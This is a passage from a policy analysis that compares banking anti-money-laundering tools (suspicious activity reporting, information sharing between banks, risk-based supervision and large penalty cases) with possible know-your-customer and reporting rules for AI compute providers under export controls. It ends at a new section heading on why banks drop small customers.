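If a government amended the 2026 remote-access rule to require reports of suspicious customers, it would first have to decide what counts as suspicious. Banks can draw on decades of criminal cases. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN published a dozen alerts and analyses on subjects such as oil smuggling and scam payments through cryptocurrency kiosks. Compute providers have no comparable cases showing what training a dangerous model looks like from outside.

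A provider can see that a customer rents thousands of chips, runs them at full load for months and keeps its data encrypted. A company training a dangerous model would do this, but so would most companies training any large model. In Takáts's terms, the provider's signal would be hardly better than a guess. A less reliable signal raises the smallest fine that makes monitoring worthwhile and lowers the largest fine that avoids indiscriminate reporting. Heavy penalties for failing to notice danger would therefore produce many reports about ordinary customers, probably biased toward foreign ones.

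A customer that is hiding its identity is easier to recognize, and there are few enough large customers that false alarms matter less than in banking. Suppose, in another invented example, that 500 customers rent large clusters and five of them are fronts for restricted companies. A check that catches 90 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag four or five fronts and about five honest customers. An official could investigate each one by hand.

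A government could therefore start with a short list of events that a provider must report. The provider should be able to confirm each event from its own records, without guessing what the computing is for.

| Event | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A customer asks for more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, then withdraws when asked who owns it | It found a cheaper provider |
| Accounts in different names share an owner or payment method, and together exceed that amount | They belong to subsidiaries of one group |
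| A reseller will not say who is using a large cluster | It signed a confidentiality agreement |
| An ownership document proves to be false | Someone made a clerical error |

Some of the markers that Egan and Heim suggested, such as funding of unclear origin, would require providers to guess what to report. A provider that could be fined for guessing wrong would have the same reason as a bank to file reports defensively.

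The main drawback of a published list is that evaders can read it. Takáts notes that American regulators deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not rely on simple rules to avoid a report. A compute rule could keep some of that uncertainty by letting providers report anything else that worries them, with protection from lawsuits and no penalty for not reporting. An engineer who saw a customer preparing an attack on a hospital network could then report it, and the provider would have no reason to report every unusual account. Some providers would stay silent to protect a valuable customer, so there would still need to be penalties for failing to report the listed events.

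The agency that receives the reports should also record from the start what it did with each one and whether it led to anything. That would be practical with a few hundred reports a year, and the records would show which events belong on the list.

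## Information sharing between banks and governments

If the furniture importer had deposited its $9,000 sums at six different banks, each bank would have seen one unremarkable deposit. A detective might already have suspected the owner but not known which banks to ask. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2024) warns that criminals exploit these "information silos" by running accounts at several banks. AML Intelligence (2023) reports an estimate that criminals launder €16 billion a year in the Netherlands, often through networks spread across several banks.

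Governments have tried three remedies. They send suspects' names to banks, protect banks that exchange information with each other, and set up standing partnerships that work on cases or data together.

### Asking every bank about a suspect

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets an investigator ask thousands of financial firms at once whether they have dealt with a suspect. FinCEN (2025) describes the procedure:

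- The investigator's agency certifies that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing.
- FinCEN posts the suspect's name, address and other identifying details on a secure website, and notifies the firms every two weeks.
- Each firm searches for accounts the suspect held in the past 12 months and for transactions outside an account in the past six.
- A firm that finds a match has two weeks to report it. A firm that finds nothing does not reply.

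An investigator who gets a match learns only where to look. The agency still needs a subpoena or another legal order to get account statements. In an early version of the program, FinCEN had banks reply by putting an "X" next to a matching name on a form.

In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies. FinCEN counted 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each subject. All but 58 of the requests concerned money laundering. The program reached 13,887 firms, so if every firm searched for every name, they made about 96 million searches and found a match in about one of every 1,500. Each search takes little effort because software does it.

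Agencies that used the program told FinCEN (2021) that each request turned up an average of ten new accounts and 47 new transactions, and that 95 percent of requests contributed to arrests or indictments. But an agency whose request produced nothing useful had less reason to send feedback, and "contributed" could describe a very minor role. The new accounts are better evidence that the program helped, because investigators did not already know about them.

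### Banks that compare notes

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act covers information sharing between financial firms. An importer's bank could ask another bank whether the company also deposits cash there, and the two banks could then combine what they know in a joint suspicious activity report. Without the section's legal protection, the customer could sue a bank for sharing its suspicions.

To qualify for the protection, a bank must notify FinCEN every year that it is taking part and check that the other firm has registered too, as JD Supra's *FinCEN Provides New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* explains. It also needs procedures to keep the information secure and confidential, according to Banker's Compliance Consulting's *FinCEN’s 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020). The other firm does not have to answer a request for information.

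In June 2026 FinCEN issued guidance that banks may share information when they suspect fraud, even if they cannot identify any proceeds being laundered. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026) adds that banks may share in real time, and may warn another firm without knowing whether the suspect is that firm's customer. The U.S. Department of the Treasury lists surveillance video and internet addresses among the information they can share.

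Banks cannot be sure that a court would agree with FinCEN. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* quotes Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, who cautions that the law's protection covers money laundering rather than fraud and that no court has tested that protection. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

More than 7,200 firms had registered by fiscal 2025, and about 65,480 suspicious activity reports mentioned section 314(b). The share of all reports is:

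65,480 ÷ 4,800,000 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percent

About 1,690 firms filed reports that mentioned sharing information through the program, fewer than a quarter of the firms registered for it. This count misses cases where a bank talked to another bank and then cleared the customer, or filed a report without mentioning the conversation. Even so, most registered firms seem to use the program rarely or never.

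### What a bank must keep secret

A bank may not give another bank a suspicious activity report or reveal that one exists, even under section 314(b), though banks preparing a joint report can discuss it with each other. A bank can share the facts behind a report, such as the dates, amounts and parties. It can also discuss those facts with the customer, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists.

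Many banks had been telling customers almost nothing for fear of breaking the rule that keeps suspicious activity reports secret. When regulators asked for ideas on payment fraud in 2025, commenters asked how a bank could explain closing an account. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four bank and credit union regulators on September 2, says that a bank may tell a customer it is closing or restricting an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. The bank may also ask where money came from and discuss the transactions that concerned it. Even if the customer guesses that the bank has filed a report, the bank has not broken the rule as long as it does not reveal one.

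Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) interprets the statement as a sign that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming. But the statement doesn't change any legal requirement or give customers a right to an explanation, so a cautious bank can still decline to give one.

### Standing partnerships in Britain and Singapore

Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) began as a pilot in 2015. Investigators bring a case to the taskforce, and its members search their own records for accounts and connections. A 2013 law protects firms from claims that they breached a customer's confidence when they give the National Crime Agency (NCA) information for its work. Membership has grown from 12 organizations to more than 200, including telephone and technology companies.

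The National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025) credits the partnership with identifying more than 10,000 criminal accounts over the decade and with intelligence that led directly to more than 419 arrests. The National Economic Crime Centre's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* reports 1,638 accounts, 326 new suspects and 105 arrests for the latest year. It also counts £47.2 million that the authorities "identified, restrained, seized, filed for civil recovery", a total that covers more than the money actually taken from criminals.

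The annual figure of 105 arrests is not comparable with the average of about 42 a year over the decade, because it includes results the taskforce produced "directly or indirectly", while the ten-year figure counts only arrests that its intelligence led to directly. The NCA, which runs the centre, produced both figures, and neither shows how many of the arrests would have happened without the taskforce.

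Since a pilot in 2024, the NCA has gone further with Data Fusion, in which bank staff and investigators analyze account and transaction data as one team. Eight large banks take part. Since July 2025, the team has sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and more than 50 to banks, though these counts don't measure how much crime it stopped. In a case from the pilot that the NCA chose to publicize, the intelligence helped investigators arrest four suspected launderers. They then released two on bail and two under investigation.

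American banks have a looser arrangement called FinCEN Exchange, through which officials brief them on subjects such as fentanyl and Iranian sanctions evasion. This partly addresses banks' complaint that they never hear whether their reports were useful. In 2019 GAO found that feedback to individual banks was irregular and reached few of them. GAO has since reported that FinCEN has taken steps to expand this feedback.

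Singapore moved information sharing onto an online platform called COSMIC in April 2024. The central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), built it with six large commercial banks. A bank whose customer shows certain warning signs can ask another member about the customer, volunteer a warning, or add the customer to a watchlist. The platform covers only three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* describes sharing as voluntary at this stage. MAS and the police unit that receives suspicious transaction reports can read everything on the platform, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*.

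Fintech News Singapore reports that COSMIC has led banks to file additional reports and close a "significant number" of suspicious accounts, but gives no figures. Account closures are also a poor measure of success, because banks can close innocent customers' accounts too. Singapore Law Watch's *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* says that the Financial Action Task Force recommended expanding the platform, and MAS plans to add banks and types of risk within two years.

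### The Dutch attempt to pool everyone's transactions

The British and Singaporean schemes mostly start with someone who already looks suspicious. In 2020, five Dutch banks founded a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to search their combined transactions for suspects whom no single bank had noticed. NL Times' *Dutch banks want to team up to fight money laundering* puts the number of transactions at 10 billion a year.

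Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) explains the plan. Each bank would send encrypted transaction data to TMNL, which would link the transactions and look for unusual patterns. TMNL would then alert the banks concerned, and each would decide whether to report to the Dutch financial intelligence unit. The banks would not see each other's data. In the importer's case, TMNL could have connected all six deposits even if none of the six banks had suspected anything.

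The banks decided to wind TMNL down in July 2024 because its model was incompatible with the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation (O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024). The Dutch financial intelligence unit thought the decision was premature (O'Donoghue, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*, 2024).

Article 75 of the regulation, which applies from July 2027, gives banks a legal basis to form partnerships and exchange customers' identities, transactions and risk assessments, as well as the banks' own suspicions. But they can share this information only about customers who appear to be high-risk, who fall into certain categories requiring closer checks, or about whom a bank needs more information to judge the risk. Supervisors must also review a partnership's safeguards before it starts. TMNL could not easily work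 within those limits, because it had to look at ordinary customers' payments to find the unusual ones.

Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) nevertheless says the new rules allow more cooperation than before, which is true for banks that already have a suspect. Europe has in effect given up some ability to discover unknown networks to keep most people's payments out of a common pool. Singapore is testing pooling for the narrower purpose of detecting scams. MLex's *Singapore central bank pilots cross-bank AI to detect scams earlier* (2026) describes a trial in which five banks combine transaction data, with identifying details replaced by codes.

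### When one bank's suspicion spreads

When banks share their decisions to refuse customers, one bank's mistake can spread to the others. If six banks each wrongly refuse one innocent customer in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all six will refuse only one innocent customer in a trillion. If the other five simply follow the first bank's decision, the figure is one in 100. Real banks' mistakes overlap because banks worry about the same nationalities and types of business, so the true difference between these figures is smaller. But a second bank can also mistake the first bank's refusal for new evidence against the customer, and a third can then count both refusals.

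Singapore's main safeguard is that a bank should not drop a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, including the customer's place on its watchlist, according to The Edge Singapore. Article 75 similarly requires a European bank to assess the information for itself before acting on it, and to record any that it used in deciding to drop a customer. In *On the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill*, Leon Perera, an opposition member of Singapore's parliament, argued that the law specified when a bank could share information but was less clear about when it should.

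These safeguards are hard to enforce because a bank that wants to drop a customer can usually find another reason. A record of what the bank relied on helps only if someone reviews it. Customers also need to know roughly what the suspicion is before they can correct it, so the American statement on talking to customers is more useful than its modest legal effect suggests.

### What computing companies already share

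Some AI and cloud companies already exchange information, mainly about attacks and model safety. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest American cloud providers. The agreement does not set up a shared way to check who is renting chips.

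A British anti-fraud scheme is closer to what compute providers would need. Criminals use SIM cards to verify online accounts, and those accounts stay open after a phone company cuts the numbers off. The National Economic Crime Centre describes how phone companies now share blocked numbers through Stop Scams UK, a membership body, so that banks and technology platforms can check their own records and find the accounts. Sharing an identifier from a customer who has broken a rule carries less risk for innocent customers than sharing a general suspicion.

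In 2014, American regulators gave part of the antitrust guidance that Egan and Heim later asked for. They said that properly designed exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. A 2015 act added an antitrust exemption for such exchanges, but it lapsed for several weeks in 2025 before Congress temporarily extended it. The exemption was written for technical signs of an attack, so it would not clearly cover a warning that a customer had lied about who owns it.

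Without an exemption, two providers face a fairly low risk if they compare facts about one suspected front company and each then decides independently whether to serve it. The risk is much greater if they discuss prices or spare capacity, or agree that neither will serve the company.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars a company that sells computing to the public from volunteering customer records to the government, except in cases such as an emergency or with the customer's consent. The act lets the company give private companies records other than the content of customers' data. An American provider can therefore warn a competitor more easily than it can warn the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), unless contracts or other privacy laws forbid it from warning the competitor. Data centers in Malaysia or Thailand would also have to follow local law, which an American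 exemption could not override.

### What to copy for computing

The four bank schemes would carry very different amounts of information if a government adapted them for computing:

| Scheme | What providers would send | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Query about named parties | Whether a listed company or person is a customer, and how many chips it rents | Finds only parties the government already suspects |
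| Exchange between providers | Names, owners and payment details of customers caught evading checks | Needs protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims |
| Joint team, as in Britain | Customer files and usage records for particular cases | Needs permanent staff and a secure place to work |
| Pooled monitoring, as in the Netherlands | Every large customer's usage | Exposes competitors' plans and needs the most new law |

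The query looks like the least burdensome option. If BIS sent 200 names a year to 50 large providers, they would run 10,000 searches in total, compared with about 96 million under section 314(a). Providers would also need few new systems, because they already keep customer lists for billing. BIS can already subpoena records in export investigations, and it could make answering queries a condition of export licenses for foreign data centers.

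A query would also show BIS a customer's total chips across providers, which no single provider can see. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s from each of three unconnected data centers. Each rental is well below the 758 H100s that trigger the 2026 rule, and the rule adds up chips only across linked data centers. From the three replies, BIS would learn that the company had 1,200 chips in all.

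But the answers would depend on customer checks, which could miss a hidden owner like Lin. BIS should therefore include known subsidiaries, directors and payment accounts in each query, because a front company may change its name but still pay from the same account.

Investigations would be harder to keep secret than in banking. A bank has little to gain from warning one suspect among millions of customers, but a data center may depend on a handful of tenants for most of its income. BIS would need a ban on warning the customer, and should tell providers whether to keep serving the customer during the investigation. Otherwise a provider might cut the customer off at once, which would alert the customer to the investigation.

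## Risk-based supervision and penalties

If a customer brings a bank $10,001 in cash in one day, the bank must file a currency transaction report, and an examiner can check the records to see whether it did. The Bank Secrecy Act also requires each bank to run an anti-money-laundering program that suits its risks, and competent examiners can disagree about whether a bank's program does. Lawyers call the reporting requirement a rule and the program requirement a standard.

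A fixed rule is easy to enforce, but it applies equally to a busy restaurant and a drug dealer. A standard lets a bank match its scrutiny to the risk, spending an afternoon on a furniture importer's cash and a minute on a teacher's salary. Someone then has to judge whether the bank used that discretion well.

### How a standard becomes a checklist

The Financial Action Task Force made the risk-based approach central to its standards in February 2012. It had already allowed banks to vary some checks by risk. Under the rewritten first recommendation, countries and firms should assess their risks and take stronger measures where the risks are higher, and may take simpler ones where the risks are lower. Supervisors should also divide their time according to risk.

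In an examination, this approach can easily turn back into a checklist. Suppose the importer's bank rates the company low-risk and it later turns out to be a front. To show that the rating was unreasonable, an examiner has to reconstruct what the bank knew and argue that a sensible banker would have decided differently, which is much harder than opening the file and finding that an invoice is missing. An examiner who approves a bank shortly before a scandal also risks more blame than one who asks for too much paperwork. Banks respond by keeping records to satisfy the examiner, and their analysts spend hours explaining why ordinary payments are not suspicious.

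In its April 2026 proposal to change the program requirements, FinCEN (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that supervision has too often had a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Some documentation is still necessary, because a bank that keeps no records can always claim afterwards that it had good reasons for its decisions.

### The 2026 proposals

FinCEN's proposal covers banks, casinos, securities brokers and several other types of firm. It replaces a 2024 proposal that many commenters found too prescriptive. A firm would have to "establish" a program, which means designing it, and then "maintain" it, which means carrying it out "in all material respects". The design would have to include a way to assess risks, written controls, independent testing, staff training and a compliance officer based in the United States.

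Under FinCEN's proposal, once a bank had designed a proper program, regulators could take enforcement action or serious supervisory action over how it carried out the program only if the failure was "significant or systemic". A bank that never designed a proper program would not get this protection. An analyst at the importer's bank wrongly closing one alert would be an isolated mistake. But if the bank had so few analysts that it regularly left alerts unread, the failure would probably be serious enough for action, since Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists inadequate resources among FinCEN's examples of a material failure.

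FinCEN also wants to stop banks from relying on "paper programs". If a bank's own tests show that a new type of customer is high-risk, but the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk, its program is no longer properly designed and the bank loses the protection. Bank regulators acting under FinCEN's authority would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking serious supervisory action, and consider any views it offered.

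Three other federal regulators issued matching proposals in April. On July 7, the Federal Reserve proposed similar requirements for the banks it supervises. None of the proposals appears to be final, since Morrison Foerster still described them as proposals on October 26. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) explains that FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final rule. The existing requirements will therefore probably last until at least late 2027.

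FinCEN's main argument is that banks know their customers and risks better than regulators do. Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) notes that examiners and auditors would have to avoid replacing a bank's reasonable judgment with their own. Commenters on the 2024 version worried that examiners would punish a bank for moving staff away from low-risk customers. In its summary of the new proposal, FinCEN (2026) promises to move away from "check-the-box" compliance and says banks would produce more useful information about serious threats.

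The law firm McGuireWoods, on its blog Subject to Inquiry (2026), doubts that much would change at banks with mature programs. FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the bureau took action only over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". The firm notes that FinCEN has not precisely defined "significant or systemic" and is asking the public whether it should. The proposal does not provide better training for the examiners who would have to apply the new standard.

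A more basic problem is that a bank saves money by rating its risks low, even though it may know them best. The proposal gives banks more discretion and makes regulators slower to act when banks misuse it. The provision about ignored test results is the strongest safeguard, but a bank can weaken it by testing less or using easier tests.

### HSBC and Mexico's risk rating

HSBC's American bank rated Mexico in its lowest risk category from 2006 to 2009. It monitored wire transfers only from customers in higher-risk countries, so it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. Traffickers in Mexico deposited cash in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows, and the Justice Department found that at least $881 million in drug money, including money from the Sinaloa cartel, passed through the American bank.

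In 2008, Mexican officials told the head of HSBC Mexico about a recording in which a drug lord called the bank the place to launder money. The group's head office knew of serious weaknesses there but did not warn HSBC's American bank.

In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit. The settlement also covered transactions that broke US sanctions. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the Justice Department filed charges and promised to drop them after five years if HSBC improved. The department charged no HSBC employees. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to prosecute the bank, partly because the officials feared that doing so would harm the financial system.

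HSBC's American bank increased its anti-money-laundering staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012, before the settlement, while investigators were pressing the bank. It also ended 109 correspondent relationships because of their risk. The Justice Department dropped the charges in 2017. In 2021, Britain's financial regulator fined HSBC £64 million for weak transaction monitoring in Britain between 2010 and 2018, a period that included all five years of the American agreement.

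### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske, Denmark's largest bank, acquired its Estonian branch in 2007 when it bought a Finnish bank. The branch had about 10,000 customers from outside Estonia, many of them shell companies used by people in Russia and other former Soviet countries. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which Danske hired to investigate, found that about €200 billion had passed through these customers' accounts by 2015. It considered a large part of the payments suspicious but could not say how much of the money was criminal.

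Russia's central bank warned Danske about its Estonian branch's customers in 2007. The next year, Danske dropped a plan to move the branch onto the group's computer system because of the cost, so headquarters had to rely heavily on what the branch said about its own controls. In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading unit, told executives in Copenhagen that the branch had knowingly dealt with criminals. Internal auditors soon confirmed serious problems, but Danske took nearly two more years to wind down the business.

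The branch had moved about $160 billion through American correspondent banks, and Danske had misled those banks about its controls. In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty in New York to conspiracy to commit bank fraud, and paid about $2 billion in total to American and Danish authorities. Danish prosecutors dropped their case against Thomas Borgen, the former chief executive, in 2021. Estonian prosecutors charged several former branch employees.

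Estonia ordered Danske's branch to close in 2019, and the bank left the Baltic states and Russia. The European Union later created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority that will directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial groups from 2028. Other Baltic cases have continued, and in October 2026 New York's financial regulator fined the Swedish bank SEB $33 million over transactions from its Latvian and Lithuanian branches between 2015 and 2019, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026).

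### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, expected its compliance managers to keep spending flat while the business grew. The Justice Department found that TD's software did not monitor about 92 percent of its transaction volume, or $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts.

One launderer, Da Ying Sze, gave TD Bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. After he bought bank checks with a large amount of cash, one employee asked a colleague how this was not money laundering, and the colleague replied that it "100% is". TD also left Sze's name off more than 500 currency transaction reports. Because these reports fall under a fixed rule, prosecutors could count the violations without arguing about TD's judgment.

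TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges including conspiracy to launder money, and paid about $3 billion. Prosecutors charged Sze, other launderers and several low-level employees, but announced no charges against senior executives. TD had to accept independent monitors, and its chief executive retired early. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also barred TD's American banks from growing beyond about $434 billion in assets. The Wealth Advisor calls this cap a "rare and severe penalty".

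### Repeat failures at UBS and Bank of America

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, paid $14.5 million in penalties in 2018, partly because its software did not properly monitor wires in foreign currencies. According to FinCEN, $5 million of this went to the Treasury because the rest overlapped with other regulators' penalties. UBS promised to fix the problem soon, but then failed to monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10 billion. It did not tell FinCEN, which found out through an investigation that followed a regulatory examination.

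In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS another $125 million, and UBS admitted willful violations. UBS must also pay an outside firm to review its program and look for transactions that UBS should have reported, though FinCEN will waive up to $15 million of the fine to cover these costs if UBS makes the recommended changes. Willkie's *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher Again* (2026) notes that this was the second record penalty against a securities broker in five months. UBS's own first penalty clearly did not persuade it to fix its software, and it is too early to know whether the new one, which is more than eight times as large, will.

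Bank of America's case shows that a bank can save money by monitoring too little. Its software gave points to alerts, grouped them by customer, and opened an investigation only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), staff originally chose the threshold by judgment. The bank's tests later found that 38 to 45 percent of groups just below the threshold should have led to a suspicious activity report. In 2023 the head of financial crimes had a manager repeat a test that had produced unfavorable results, and the second test found that the software worked as intended.

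In December 2024, the OCC ordered Bank of America to improve its anti-money-laundering program (OCC, 2024). In October 2026, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty, and the bank admitted willful violations. The OCC's $750 million penalty counts toward that total (International Business Times, *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*). The bank responded that it has spent billions on technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime (ETV Bharat, *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine*, 2026).

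FinCEN estimated that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars. When the bank finally lowered its threshold in December 2023, it expected to need about 750 more staff. If each costs $150,000 a year, which is an assumption, the saving over the previous six years was:

750 × $150,000 × 6 = $675 million

On these figures, a $1.2 billion penalty outweighs the saving only if the bank expects a more than 56 percent chance of having to pay it. Getting caught costs more than the penalty, because the bank must also pay lawyers and clear the backlog. Nothing in the case shows that managers made this calculation.

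FinCEN's 2026 proposal would probably not have protected Bank of America, even if the bank had argued that its program was well designed but badly carried out. Under FinCEN's example, a bank that ignores its own test results would lose the protection, and failures on this scale would probably be systemic anyway.

### Do penalties change banks?

Some research supports the view that banks treat fines as a business cost. In *Financial Penalties and Bank Performance* (2017), the economists Hannes Köster and Matthias Pelster studied 671 penalties on 68 listed banks between 2007 and 2014. Penalties were associated with lower pre-tax profits but had no clear relationship with after-tax profits, partly because banks could deduct some of them. Share prices tended to rise when a penalty was announced. Köster and Pelster suggest that investors were relieved to see cases closed, and that the penalties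 were smaller than the gains from misconduct.

Their study covers all kinds of misconduct and measures profits rather than what banks did next. The United States has also tightened its rules on deducting penalties since then. The Italian inspection study by Gara and colleagues provides more direct evidence on behavior. Banks filed more reports after regulators acted against them, with no clear loss of quality. Most of the regulators' measures were far smaller than the fines on HSBC or TD, which suggests that regular inspections can change how banks behave without enormous penalties.

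Banks in the large cases also changed their operations rather than only paying penalties. HSBC hired hundreds of people and Danske left four countries. These changes are easy to show a regulator, but they don't prove that a bank has become better at recognizing criminals. Banks under pressure can also overcomply by filing reports defensively or dropping legitimate customers. Leaving may only move the problem to other banks. After JPMorgan stopped handling dollar payments for Danske's Estonian branch in 2013, the branch continued to use other American correspondent banks.

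Penalties do change banks, but large fines that arrive years later are a poor way to improve their judgment. UBS and Bank of America could both expect to go unpunished for a long time. More frequent testing would shorten that time, and so would tips from employees, whom FinCEN can now reward when a case brings penalties above $1 million. A growth cap like TD's is harder to treat as a cost, because the bank must fix the problem to have it lifted. Its main disadvantage is that it also limits lending to customers who did nothing wrong.

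### Rules and judgment for data centers

Fixed rules work well for facts that a compute provider already records, such as who signed the contract and how many chips the customer rents. BIS could also set fixed rules for keeping ownership papers and answering official queries by a deadline. Examiners could check compliance with these rules without knowing much about AI.

Providers may have to use judgment on other questions, such as whether what a customer says about its owners is believable, whether a reseller checks its own customers properly, or whether a developer is really training a model for someone else. BIS could demand a document for each of these, but it would then mainly be assessing providers' paperwork rather than their judgment.

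Bank of America's testing method is a better way to examine judgment. Its testers reviewed cases just below the software's threshold and counted those it should have caught. BIS could likewise take a random sample of customers that rent slightly fewer than 758 H100s, investigate their ownership and links to other customers from scratch, and compare the results with the provider's files. One miss might be bad luck, but several would be strong evidence of a weak program, even if the files were complete.

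Supervising computing providers requires investigators who can trace ownership through foreign company registers, engineers who can tell from usage and network records whether several accounts are working as one cluster, and people who understand resale contracts. The traditional inspections abroad by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) check mainly whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. An inspector who finds a rack of chips in the right building in Malaysia still doesn't know who is using it over the internet. BIS also lacks the regular access to foreign data centers that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has to American banks, so it would have to make access to records a condition of the export license.

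### What the presumption of knowledge encourages

A law that punishes only sellers who know of a forbidden use can encourage them not to ask. The 2026 remote-access rule counters this by presuming the seller has this knowledge when a data center does not describe its customer checks. The seller therefore needs that description before it ships, so a data center that wants more chips has to provide it.

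The seller has less reason to check the answer. A well-written KYC policy may be enough to avoid the presumption, and the seller could lose the sale if further questions uncover a new warning sign. The maximum civil fine for a large export violation is twice the value of the transaction. If a seller earns $6 million on a $30 million sale, the fine could reach $60 million. A seller that considered only the fine would take the risk whenever it thought the chance of paying it was below 10 percent. A ban on exporting would deter sellers more because, like TD's growth cap, it threatens future business.

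Cautious sellers may instead overreact by selling only to well-known American cloud companies and refusing a small Thai data center whose honest answers are harder to check. The presumption also puts little pressure on a data center that already has all the chips it needs, although it remains responsible for its own licenses.

BIS could reduce these problems by specifying what a seller must do to overcome the presumption. It might require the seller to check the data center's five largest customers against independent records every year. A seller that did this and was still deceived would be protected, but one that had only collected forms would not. As in FinCEN's proposal, the protection should lapse if the seller finds a weakness through its checks and does nothing about it.

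The data center should also face a penalty for lying to the seller, since a false customer list would be easier to prove than a careless check. American prosecutors built their case against Danske largely on what it had told its correspondent banks, and export regulations already forbid misleading BIS through another person.

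## Compliance costs and the withdrawal of services

Bank of America probably saved money by monitoring its customers too little. A bank can also save money by refusing the customers who need the most monitoring, and it has more reason to do so when the checks are expensive and the customer is small.

### What eleven banks spent

The best American cost figures come from GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). GAO picked 11 banks and credit unions of different sizes and estimated what each spent on staff, software and outside firms to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at a bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Compliance took a larger share of operating expenses at smaller institutions, about 2 percent at the three smallest compared with about 0.6 percent at the three largest.

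Customer checks were the most expensive duty, averaging 29 percent of compliance costs, followed by reporting at 28 percent. Nearly all the reporting cost came from suspicious activity reports. Banks spent about 83 percent of the cost of these reports on monitoring and investigating alerts and only about 7 percent on completing and filing them, so a shorter form would save little. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts to produce nine reports.

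At the 11 banks studied, currency transaction reports cost about $7 each and took about 3 percent of compliance spending. At that price, the 20.9 million reports filed in fiscal 2023 would have cost about $146 million. This estimate is rough because 11 banks cannot represent the industry, but it suggests that raising the $10,000 threshold would save banks less than one might expect from the number of reports.

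Small institutions often do by hand what large ones have automated. In 2018, FinCEN sent 28 lists of suspects under section 314(a), and one credit union with seven employees searched its records by hand for each name. That took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours over the year. Most of the other institutions needed an hour or less per list.

Other costs grow with the number of customers. The largest bank spent about $3.7 million preparing for the 2016 rule on beneficial owners, or roughly $100 for each company account it opened in 2018. The credit union that searched by hand opened only one such account and spent less than $100.

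GAO's cost figures exclude fines, office space, sanctions checks and the value of the business that banks turned away. GAO did not assess the quality of the banks' programs.

### Estimates for the whole industry

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells customer-checking software, paid the research firm Forrester for a 2023 survey that produced a much larger estimate. It put the cost of financial-crime compliance at $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada, and $206 billion worldwide. The previous worldwide estimate was $274 billion. Banks are unlikely to have cut their costs by a quarter so quickly, and much of the drop is probably due to differences in method.

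The Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, which large banks funded through their membership, found that 19 institutions spent about $2.4 billion a year on compliance. The average of $126 million each is six times the highest figure in GAO's sample. Some of the difference reflects the size of the banks. The estimates also differ in whether they count sanctions checks and overheads, and Forrester extrapolated from the firms that answered to those that did not. A software seller and banks that want lighter duties both benefit if compliance looks expensive. Their numbers could still be right, but this is a reason to prefer GAO's where the two can be compared.

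No US agency appears to have published a recent total of compliance costs for the whole industry. In September 2025 FinCEN proposed a survey of costs at casinos, money services businesses and other firms outside banking, which would fill part of the gap. Even an accurate total would overstate the burden of the law, because banks would check their customers anyway to prevent fraud and bad loans.

### Why a bank drops a small customer

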